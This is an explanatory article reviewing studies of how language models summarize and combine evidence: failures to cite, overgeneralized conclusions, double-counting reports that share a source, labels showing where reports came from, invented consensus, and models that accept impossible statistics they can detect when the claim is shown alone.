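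A model can also credit too few sources. According to *Attributable by Construction* (2026), models that write a summary in one step tend to cite only the best-matching document even when several support the statement. Before writing starts, the paper's proposed system links each claim to a passage in a particular document, groups claims that mean the same thing, and keeps the passages for all of them. The summary may contain only sentences linked to these groups. This prevents citations from shifting to another document during writing, but if the system groups two different claims by mistake, the citations will also be wrong.

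Some models fail to cite even when their reasoning refers to the right documents. Zhao and colleagues found that only 12 of 256 answers from Qwen3-4B contained any citation. In 74 cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cite, but it did so in just eight of those answers.

### Stretching a finding beyond its study

In one clinical trial, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarized the trial as showing that the drug is an effective and safe treatment option for these patients. The summary omits the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, and its safety claim is broader than the trial's conclusion.

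The example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, who compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They classed a conclusion as generalized if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalized conclusion. The summaries had more:

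| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The study's headline range of 26% to 73% is the increase over the original 20% for the first three models. Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion across the models tested, except Claude. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, reduced the odds by 76%.

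The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize 100 full medical articles and compared the results with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds exaggerate the difference when an outcome is common. For example, if 20% of the expert summaries had a generalized conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 55% of the models' summaries had one. The experts were also specialists writing for other specialists, and press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might do worse.

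A weakness of the study is that it measures wording without assessing whether a broader claim was justified. It counts changing "was frequent" to "is common" as an overgeneralization, just as it counts the dulaglutide summary. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. A change of tense may do no harm in a summary for the public, but the official deciding about alarms needs to know which wards and patients the trials included.

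No direct replication seems to have appeared. A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests that one possible cause is models interpreting general scientific statements more broadly than the scientists who wrote them may intend. It adds that a broad interpretation is sometimes appropriate, for instance when other research supports it.

Newer models also change how certain a finding sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrite single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. Depending on the model and the task, between 13% and 75% of the outputs expressed a different degree of certainty from the original, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Qwen3-8B, for example, presented a lung disease as the cause of an abnormality when the radiology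 report had listed it as one possible explanation. GPT-5.4-mini judged the changes in certainty, and human annotators agreed with each other only weakly, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. Summarizing in layers also rewrites text repeatedly, so it may inflate certainty too.

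### Reading one paper and combining many

Other research shows that models can read single papers very accurately. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers in South Africa had four models answer a long questionnaire about each of 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. The team checked 75 written answers from each model by hand and found no distortions or fabrications from Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5. The smaller GPT-5 Nano had seven, including one that confused whether a cancer had spread with how common it was.

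The two larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, made 68 and 67 omissions respectively. The standard was demanding because the team compared each answer with the combined answers of three experts, who had often noticed different things. Most omissions were minor. The more serious ones included failing to comment on the sample size or mention the country of the study. Readers need these details to judge how far a finding applies.

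Models also sometimes misjudged evidence that they had read accurately. One paper used public data to compare mouse populations with breast cancer rates, a comparison that is weak evidence that a virus causes the disease. Gemini 2.5 Pro nevertheless judged that the paper met eight of ten criteria for causation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that it met all ten.

These results may not carry over to synthesis, because the models received one paper at a time and so could not merge two studies or credit one with the other's result. The number of possible mix-ups also grows faster than the number of documents. Forty reports form 780 pairs, and for each pair the official may need to know whether the two reports describe the same trial, the same kind of patient and the same outcome. If a model had a 99.9% chance of judging each pair correctly, and its errors were independent, it would have a 46% chance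 of getting all 780 right. Most pairs are easy to tell apart, so the risk comes mainly from the few that look alike.

An omission from a model's notes can also cause more serious errors once the model compares reports. Suppose one report found fewer falls on rehabilitation wards and another found no change on surgical wards. If the notes omit the type of ward, the two reports seem to contradict each other. If both reports had found fewer falls, the notes would seem to support a claim about hospitals in general.

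Connecting distant passages is hard even within one paper. The South African team knew of 13 contradictions in the papers. GPT-5 found one of them when it read the full texts and 12 when it received only the relevant sections. Length may not explain the whole difference, since the model also no longer had to find the relevant sections itself.

Some evidence suggests that adding documents does little harm to accuracy. In the 2024 study of news and conversations, the share of unmatched bullet points changed by at most about five percentage points for most models when the number of documents rose from two to ten, although the summaries covered fewer of the expected facts. None of these studies gave a model the same papers both separately and together, so they can't show how much accuracy a model loses by combining papers. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to have the model record each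 study's population, setting and duration separately, and then to check the comparisons between records.

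## Several reports from one source counted as several sources

Systematic reviewers count all the papers from one clinical trial as one study. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this when they check medical claims.

### Papers from the same trial

One test case concerns the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraine frequency in adults with episodic migraine. The starting evidence is the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The two papers to add are a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of ARISE, a separate trial of the same drug. Before running any model, the researchers used registration numbers and study descriptions to identify which trial each paper came from.

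The models had two tasks. In the recognition task, a model was given the starting evidence and both new papers and had to pick the one from an independent study. In the weighing task, it was given the starting evidence and only one of the new papers, and had to judge the claim overall, including whether the new paper was independent corroboration. Each request started afresh, so a model doing the weighing task didn't have access to its answer from the recognition task.

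On the first task, GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten attempts at each of three cases (migraine, asthma and kidney disease), five with the papers in each order. On the second, it marked the second paper from the original trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts per case. Qwen3-4B showed the same gap between the two tasks in two cases and gave unusable output in the third, while Ministral 3 8B showed the gap in one case. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B could not reliably identify the independent trial. They were right in five of ten attempts per case, the score a model would get by always picking the paper in the same position.

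GPT-5.5's error was narrow. When the researchers added an exact repeat of the evidence, or added nothing, it treated the evidence as unchanged in all 45 attempts. It also ignored favourable results from the wrong kind of patient and recognized opposing results as a conflict.

More explicit information helped some models. In the kidney case, the researchers either stated how the new paper related to the original trial or gave a general rule about papers that share a trial. GPT-5.5 stopped making the error with either version, while Qwen3-4B still made it every time. In later cases on HIV treatment and lung cancer, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told the models to combine evidence by trial. In both cases, GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five attempts to none, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Ministral went from five errors to none in the lung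 cancer case, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma made the error in every attempt with or without the labels.

These results may arise because GPT-5.5 takes "independent" to mean "separately published" unless someone defines the word. If so, a clear instruction should usually be enough to stop a strong model from counting several reports from one source as several sources.

The evidence is thin, though. GPT-5.5's 15 errors come from three cases, each repeated five times, and the researchers chose cases where they could identify the trial behind each paper. The error may also leave the verdict on a claim unchanged, since one good trial can be enough to support the claim. The number of studies matters most when there are few of them. If the official's archive held one trial of bed alarms and a follow-up paper on the same patients, a model with this fault would count them as two studies that agree.

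### Repeated arguments on the web

Two papers from one trial at least contain different analyses. Other experiments repeat the same content in new words. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, presents GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with 15,058 web documents that support one answer or the other. For a random 200 questions, Naphade gave each model up to ten documents that all contradicted its initial answer. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one. These are the shares of questions on which the models switched answers:

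| Model | Distinct documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 (a Flash version) | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |

When a model switched its answer, it needed an average of 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases of the same document. So the first version of the document was often not enough, and repeating it changed the answer.

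The finding that paraphrases beat distinct documents is less secure. Naphade's labelling models rated three-quarters of the documents as weak evidence, and the paragraphs came straight from web pages. One of the sample paragraphs, listed as evidence that diamond mining doesn't help local economies, is an entry from a reference list. A paraphrase of one good paragraph may persuade a model more than ten paragraphs like that. Rewriting the distinct documents in the same way would have made the comparison fairer.

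Document order also had a small effect. With one document on each side, Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer if the document supporting that answer came first. Repetition had somewhat less influence when the model had already seen both sides. In that case, distinct documents influenced Llama more than paraphrases did, but this did not hold consistently for the smaller models. Deliberately searching for opposing sources could therefore reduce the problem.

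Asking the model which document most affected its answer is an unreliable check. On only 26% of questions, Llama named the document whose removal would change its answer the most.

People also double count. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) cites experiments by Enke and Zimmermann in which people treated information from a common source as independent. In 2019, Yousif, Aboody and Keil described a similar failure, the "illusion of consensus", in which people did not distinguish true consensus from false. A reader of a model's summary is therefore unlikely to notice that the agreement it reports comes from a single source, especially if the summary doesn't list where each report came from.

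### Copied news stories

Newspapers often reprint each other's material. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. In a sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, and 22 were other licensed content. Another 27 were false matches, mostly caused by shared text such as login notices, but removing that text left the overall share at 18.9%. The true share is probably higher, because the 200,000 articles were only about 28% of the full collection and many of their matches were in the rest.

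The researchers then tested whether copies make a claim more believable to a model. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that a model had nothing to go on except the reports, and asked whether each claim was true. The reports came from different invented outlets. These are the shares of false claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three rewordings |
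|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% |
| Phi-4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% |

If a model gave copies no extra weight, the first two columns would be about equal. They are far apart for Llama and Phi-4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after one report, so copies could add little. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference between one report and three copies was not statistically significant, but it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. Some increase for different wordings would be reasonable, because those reports might be independent. But nothing in the prompt showed that they were, and anyone can quickly reword a press release three times.

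The number of outlets mattered as well as the number of copies. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and Phi-4 accepted 62%. More copies did not always increase acceptance. With ten identical copies, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for Phi-4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 85%. The researchers ruled out prompt length as the cause for Phi-4 but have no full explanation. All four models are old, and the two that copies swayed most are also small.

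### What dependent sources are worth

Sources often share something without being copies. Two trials of bed alarms may use the same faulty way of counting falls, for example. If k estimates have random errors of the same typical size, and the errors of every pair have correlation r, together they are worth this many independent estimates:

k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they are always the same. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits the formula to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. If each estimate has variance v, a measure of the spread of its errors, the average of n independent estimates has variance v ÷ n. The average of k correlated estimates has variance v × [1 + (k − 1)r] ÷ k, which is larger than v ÷ k because the shared part of the errors doesn't cancel. Setting the two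 variances equal and solving for n gives the formula.

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Forty are worth 1.95, and adding more can't raise the value above 2, because the limit is 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation. Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the value of a large number of sources. At a correlation of 0.1, the official's 40 reports would be worth about eight independent ones.

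The same applies when a model reads one document several times. Bara had model agents extract an estimate from artificial documents and combined their reports as if they were independent. With one report, the calculated range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, this fell to 26%, because the reports shared an error and combining them narrowed the range around it. Spreading the reports over 16 separate sources eliminated this drop.

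The errors in repeated readings had a correlation of about 0.72, so by the formula even an unlimited number of readings would be worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Different models share some of their errors, so using several helps less than one might expect.

### A test with known correct answers

It is hard to judge whether a model gives dependent reports the right weight without a way to calculate that weight. Shao and colleagues built puzzles that provide one. Each puzzle has a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources that make three reports each. Any single report is right 65% of the time. The researchers set the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is right to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. At 0, all six reports are independent, even though each source label is shared by three of them. At 1, reports from the same source always agree, so the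 second and third add nothing. The prompt gives all the numbers needed to calculate the probability that the answer is yes.

Suppose yes and no are equally likely at the start and all six reports say yes. If the reports are independent, each one multiplies the odds of yes by 0.65 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.86. Six reports give odds of about 41 to 1, or a probability of 0.98. If each source's reports are copies of one another, only two reports count, and the odds are about 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.78.

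The calculation for a dependence of 0.3 takes an extra step. At this level, each source is itself right 74.9% of the time, and each of its reports passes on its view correctly 80.1% of the time. If the true answer is yes, three yes reports can come about in two ways:

- The source is right and all three reports pass on its view correctly, with probability 0.749 × 0.801³, or about 0.385.
- The source is wrong and all three reports garble its view, with probability 0.251 × 0.199³, or about 0.002.

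The total is 0.387 if the true answer is yes and, by the same reasoning, 0.135 if it is no. Three yes reports from one source therefore multiply the odds by 0.387 ÷ 0.135, or about 2.87. Two such sources multiply the odds by 8.2, which gives a probability of 0.89.

| Dependence | Worth of three agreeing reports from one source | Correct probability if all six agree | Probability if each source counts once |
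|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 independent reports | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The formula for correlated estimates gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle levels instead of 1.70 and 1.27. The formula is exact for numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve, but only approximate for yes-or-no reports.

### Telling a model to count each source once

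Many systems try to prevent double counting by telling the model to count each source once. This is correct when a source's later reports are copies, but it discards evidence when they add something new. In the last column of the table, a model that follows this rule answers 0.78 when the correct probability is 0.98.

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 puzzles to four commercial models, with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. They measured the squared difference between each model's answer and the correct probability. This table shows how much the instruction reduced the average squared error, so a negative number means that it did harm:

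| Model | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | −0.023 | −0.012 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | −0.007 | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |

Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol missed the correct probability by more than 0.001 in only three puzzles between them. When given it, they followed it exactly and so reproduced all of its error. For independent reports, a squared error of 0.044 corresponds to a typical miss of 21 percentage points.

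Claude Haiku 5.5 tends to overcount. When a source's three reports were copies, it gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports instead of one. The instruction corrected this, but it also made Haiku discard useful evidence when the reports were mostly independent. GPT-6 Luna tends to undercount, and often just repeats the starting probability. It mostly failed to follow the instruction, yet its answers improved somewhat on the puzzles with independent reports. Checking whether a model follows an instruction is therefore a poor test of whether the instruction helps.

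The researchers also tried a gentler note, which said that copies add no information, that separate reports from one source may add some, and that the models should avoid counting too much or too little. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it also helped little. It reduced Haiku's error on copies by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the strict instruction. Grouping the reports under source headings made little difference on average.

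The near-perfect scores of the two strongest models show that they can do the calculation when they have the numbers, but in real work nobody supplies them. When the researchers described dependence in words and withheld the exact settings, Opus came within 0.001 of the full-information answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and Sol in 435. No reader could reliably match that answer without the settings, so the drop doesn't indicate poor reasoning. An official with 40 reports has no exact figures for dependence either, and doesn't know how reliable each report is.

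When several papers report the same trial, it is safer to count the trial once but read every paper. Krishna and colleagues did this with a grouping instruction that kept all the papers under consideration. A follow-up paper may be the only one that mentions an injury, and a model told to ignore everything after the first report would miss it.

### When models discount exact repeats

Some experiments suggest that models handle repetition well. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave nine models arithmetic problems with messages that proposed an answer. A second, different message that agreed with the first moved the models further towards that answer, but by less than the first had. Most models largely discounted an exact copy of the first message.

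Other results are mixed. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes one experiment in which duplicating a retrieved passage word for word did not change answer accuracy, and another in which repetition from a single source swayed models as strongly as a real preference among several sources. The second experiment used contradictory claims, where repetition could act as a tiebreaker.

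Much of the disagreement may come from whether the copies named the same source or different ones. Kawada and Kellis repeated the same message from the same tool. In the news test, Llama 3.2 also gave no extra weight to three copies from one outlet, but it accepted most of the claims when the copies were attributed to three different outlets. GPT-5.5 recognized exact repeats every time and failed only when a new paper reported an old trial. The type of task may matter too, because a model can work out an arithmetic answer but can't check a claim about an unknown person.

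Discounting exact repeats would therefore help little in a typical evidence synthesis. The official's six reports of a 25% reduction in falls would have different authors, different wording, and perhaps different additional findings.

### Labels that show where a report came from

A program can't always tell from the text of several reports whether they share a source. Bara proves this for the general case, because the same set of reports could come from one source or from several independent ones, and the right conclusion depends on which. Two laboratories that independently get the same result may describe it in nearly the same words, while two summaries of one study may look quite different. Bara also tested a program that estimates the number of sources from the similarity of the reports. Changing how the reports presented their content shifted its estimate by 1.4 sources, but a fourfold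 change in the real number of sources shifted it by only 0.04.

The obvious remedy is to supply provenance, but models respond to it very differently. Metales and colleagues told the models that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and so a single source. In another version, they gave no such explanation and just listed each report's outlet and original story number in a table. These are the shares of false claims that the models accepted after three identical copies:

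| Model | No label | One-source note | Table of origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71% | 74% | 42% |
| Phi-4 14B | 90% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 0% | 1% |

Phi-4 mostly ignored both labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted, since it had accepted 64% of the claims after a single unlabeled report. With the note, it also rejected true claims about invented people, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning. The forced choice between true and false partly explains this. When the researchers allowed "unsure", Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for every claim with the note, which is a sensible response to one unverified story.

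Newer models also differ in how much they use information about where reports come from. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios with conflicting reports and varied whether the reports rested on independent evidence. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol relied on the sources' track records instead and reversed its choice every time the researchers swapped those records. It may still understand independence, but someone who labels sources for it can't assume that the labels will affect its answer.

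Wrong labels can do as much damage as missing ones. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) kept the content fixed and changed only which records the system treated as one contribution. Wrongly splitting records increased the weight of the evidence by 10 to 33 percentage points, and wrongly merging records reduced it by 9 to 32.

Removing copies before the model reads the reports depends less on how the model reacts to labels. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues showed each model only the earliest report from every group of detected copies. The share of copied false claims that the models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

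The method works only if the program finds the copies. Comparing wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that three models had rewritten. A second test, which checks whether a later article contains new names, dates and figures, caught 91% of Phi-4's rewrites. It recognized only 17% of the pairs in which real articles drew on the same source, because journalists usually add details. Follow-up papers also contain new details, so for clinical trials a shared registration number is a better clue than similar text. None of these methods helps if separate sources coordinate on the same false claim.

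### Reporting disagreement instead of a consensus

A synthesis can also claim agreement when its sources openly disagree. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, propose a program that blocks such summaries. They tested it on simulated debates in which model agents act as a crisis committee with a fixed budget. One model summarizes the debate, and a stronger model checks every sentence against the record. If fewer than 95% of the sentences have support, the first model revises the summary, for up to three rounds. If the summary still fails, the program instead publishes a list of the unresolved claims and the conflicting sources.

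On average, the record supported 29% of the sentences in first drafts for debates with severe conflict and 18% for milder ones. Revision raised these figures to 62% and 59%, but the program still published a report of disagreement in 75% of the severe cases and 60% of the milder ones.

In a study of 33 people, most of them students or graduates in technical subjects, two-thirds found the ordinary summary more fluent. In a severe case, however, about three-quarters judged the report of disagreement more faithful to the evidence. They also gave it a higher average trust rating, 3.3 out of 5 compared with 2.5 for the invented compromise.

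The idea is sound, but the test probably exaggerates the benefit. The prompt pushed the writing model towards a consensus and gave it no way to say that there was none. Allowing that answer might have prevented many of the bad drafts, but the researchers didn't test this. The main score also depends on a model's judgement of which sentences have support, which no human checked. That judgement varies a lot with the checker. When the same small model wrote and checked the summaries, it wrongly approved 86% of the unsafe compromises. People might also tire of a program that blocks 60% of summaries even under mild conflict, and switch it off.

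A program that checks each sentence for support can also miss double counting. If six papers repeat the result of one trial, the sentence "six papers report fewer falls" passes because all six papers support it. To catch this false consensus, the program would also have to count the trials behind the papers, which requires reliable labels showing which trial each paper's result came from.

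## Impossible statistics noticed alone but accepted among other sources

Even an independent source may contain numbers that can't be right. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon published an experiment that tested whether language models that notice an impossible statistic when reviewing a single claim also give that claim less weight when combining it with others. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1.

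### A message thread with four sources

Each test uses an invented thread of workplace messages. In one setting, an investment firm wants to know a software company's customer retention rate. Four sources give figures: a partner at the firm, a bank, one of the software company's customers, and an analyst at the firm. The model must reply with a single best estimate. The other two settings concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a virus in a county.

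In the main comparisons, the analyst disagrees with everyone else. For example, the analyst puts retention at 75%, while the partner says 45%, the bank 48% and the customer 45%. The analyst's message comes in six forms:

- the estimate alone
- the estimate with a suitable method, based on 18 months of records for 2,400 customer accounts
- the same method with valid statistics, including a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%
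- the same method with an impossible interval of 74.97% to 75.03%
- the estimate with a technical-sounding method that doesn't suit the question
- the unsuitable method with statistics of its own

A confidence interval shows how far an estimate may be off because the sample is limited. For a share p measured in n accounts, the usual 95% interval extends this far on either side:

1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

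With p = 0.75 and n = 2,400, the margin of error is about 0.017, so the interval should run from roughly 73.3% to 76.7%. The analyst's interval is 0.06 percentage points wide, about 58 times too narrow. An interval that narrow would require about 8 million accounts. With 2,400, losing one more customer would have moved the estimate outside the interval.

The flaws in the other settings are harder to see. The advertising analyst compares seven regions that saw the campaign with seven that didn't. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14, so a test that compares the real choice with all the possible ones can't give a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large by chance) below 1 in 3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reports 0.00003. The virus analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater samples and clinical cases, but the researchers calculate that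 noise in both measurements limits their correlation to about 0.75.

### How much weight the analyst gets

The researchers measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

index = (model's estimate − c) ÷ (a − c)

Here a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other three figures. In the retention example, a is 75 and c is 46, so if the model answers 70%, the index is (70 − 46) ÷ (75 − 46), or 0.83. The index is 0 if the model answers c and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure.

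When the analyst was the only one who disagreed, a suitable method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 over the bare estimate. An unsuitable method added little, so the models were responding at least partly to whether the described method was suitable. Disclosing conflicts of interest changed the index by only 0.018. Adding impossible statistics to the suitable method increased the analyst's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

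That average hides large differences between settings. The researchers also calculated the analyst's share of the total influence of the four sources, where 25% would be equal weight. This is a rougher measure, because it averages over threads with different patterns of agreement. Each cell below gives the analyst's share, in percent, with the suitable method and no statistics, then with valid statistics, then with impossible ones:

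| Model | Retention | Advertising | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 / 72 / 60 | 66 / 77 / 80 | 74 / 75 / 84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 / 66 / 44 | 77 / 87 / 88 | 76 / 84 / 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 / 62 / 46 | 67 / 72 / 76 | 61 / 69 / 76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 / 48 / 43 | 58 / 76 / 79 | 51 / 62 / 68 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 35 / 65 / 51 | 65 / 92 / 92 | 74 / 90 / 95 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33 / 44 / 40 | 52 / 56 / 58 | 55 / 63 / 65 |

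In the retention setting, the impossible interval gave the analyst almost no extra influence with Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. In the virus setting, all six models gave the analyst more influence with the impossible correlation than with the valid one, presumably because 0.97 looks like a stronger result than 0.71. The strongest models partly allowed for validity where the flaw was most obvious, though averaging over the settings makes it seem as if the models ignored validity everywhere.

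### Reviewing one claim at a time

To test whether the models could recognize the flaws at all, the researchers showed them the analyst's claim alone and asked them to review it for statistical issues. A review counted as a detection only if it identified the specific flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the reviews, and a human checker agreed with it in 95 of 100 sampled cases.

The retention flaw is visible from the numbers alone. Opus 4.5 calculated the expected interval and described the reported one as roughly 50 times too narrow. Detecting the advertising flaw requires knowledge of how that kind of test works, and most models missed it. They may have accepted the same p-value in a thread because they were unable to recognize the error.

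The virus flaw is also a weaker test, because the paper cites published correlations of up to about 0.87 for such data, already above its theoretical limit of 0.75. A value of 0.97 is therefore highly suspicious but may not be impossible. The retention setting gives the clearest evidence of a gap between detecting a flaw and acting on it, and the gap there was only partial.

### Questioning a number and trusting its source

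The gap is clearer in the reasoning that models wrote before answering, where the researchers found that models often questioned a statistic and then endorsed the analyst anyway. In one retention test, Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" but still called the analyst's figure the most rigorous, and answered 75%. In a virus test, it wrote that the correlation of 0.97 might come from fitting past data too closely, then cited the same correlation as a strength. This analysis excludes GPT-5.4 because OpenAI doesn't reveal its full reasoning.

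Trusting the analyst was sometimes reasonable. The analyst had records of 2,400 accounts, while the partner had only an impression and the customer's figure was second-hand. The impossible interval could also have come from a typing error that didn't affect the estimate. The experiment doesn't establish how much less weight a careful person would have given the analyst. Still, a model should not treat a number it has just called suspicious as a reason to trust the source.

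The problem occurred with reasoning on or off. In both settings, the average index the three Claude models and Qwen had for valid statistics was within 0.03 of their average for impossible ones.

### Looking inside the models

The researchers also used probes on the two open models. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. If a probe can use these numbers to tell two kinds of text apart, the model represents some difference between them.

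The team trained each probe in one setting and tested it in another to see whether it generalized. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo at separating suitable from unsuitable methods, but 0.52 and 0.56 at separating valid from impossible statistics.

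The researchers conclude that models respond to whether a message reads like sound analysis, not to whether its numbers are possible. The first claim has better support than the second. The interval, the p-value and the correlation are impossible for different reasons, so a model might recognize each flaw without having one general signal for all three. A probe on OLMo scored 0.995 within the retention setting alone, though it may have picked up on the interval's unusual digits.

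### Why asking for checks made models suspicious of everything

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to check. The researchers tried three additions to its instructions:

- think carefully and evaluate all sources critically
- verify that each source's statistics are consistent, and flag any that are not
- compare the precision with the sample size, correlations with known limits and the method with the study design, and give less weight to any source that fails

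The third nearly reveals the planted flaws. Yet all three made the models more sceptical in general rather than selectively, so valid evidence lost influence along with impossible evidence.

This may be because all six models, when asked to look for statistical issues in single claims, criticized every valid claim as well. Models asked to find faults seem to report them whether or not a serious one exists. If the official had a model review 40 reports on bed alarms in this way, it would probably produce 40 lists of complaints, and the official would have no easy way to tell an impossible result from a small sample.

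### Similar gaps in other tasks

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. Its threads are also much shorter than real bodies of evidence, each with only four sources and at most one planted flaw. But several experiments on other tasks have found a similar gap.

*Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026), an early study, tested models on science questions with a fatal flaw, such as a false premise. Four older models recognized 75% to 95% of the flaws when asked whether a question had a problem, but only 10% to 35% when simply asked to answer it. All the questions were flawed, so a model that objected to every one would have scored perfectly.

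In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented 300 false statements to eight models, first alone and then inside a routine task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the statements when they appeared alone and 10% when they appeared inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99% and 68%. The task prompts discouraged unsolicited comments, which probably explains part of why the models made fewer corrections there. A request for a two-paragraph summary and nothing else may discourage corrections in the same way.

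The gap also appears when a flawed answer comes from outside. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check proposed answers to logic problems, then supplied the same answers as evidence while the models solved the problems. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected as checkers. Longer deliberation reduced this in only one model. *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that received more documents over several turns and found that acknowledging a contradiction did not make a safe recommendation more likely.

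### Newer models and narrower questions

The most recent evidence is more encouraging. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some were impossible because the load would make the beam collapse or the speed would burst the disk. A model had to calculate several quantities and report the problem as solved or not solvable. These are some of the results:

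| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid problems wrongly rejected (of 38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

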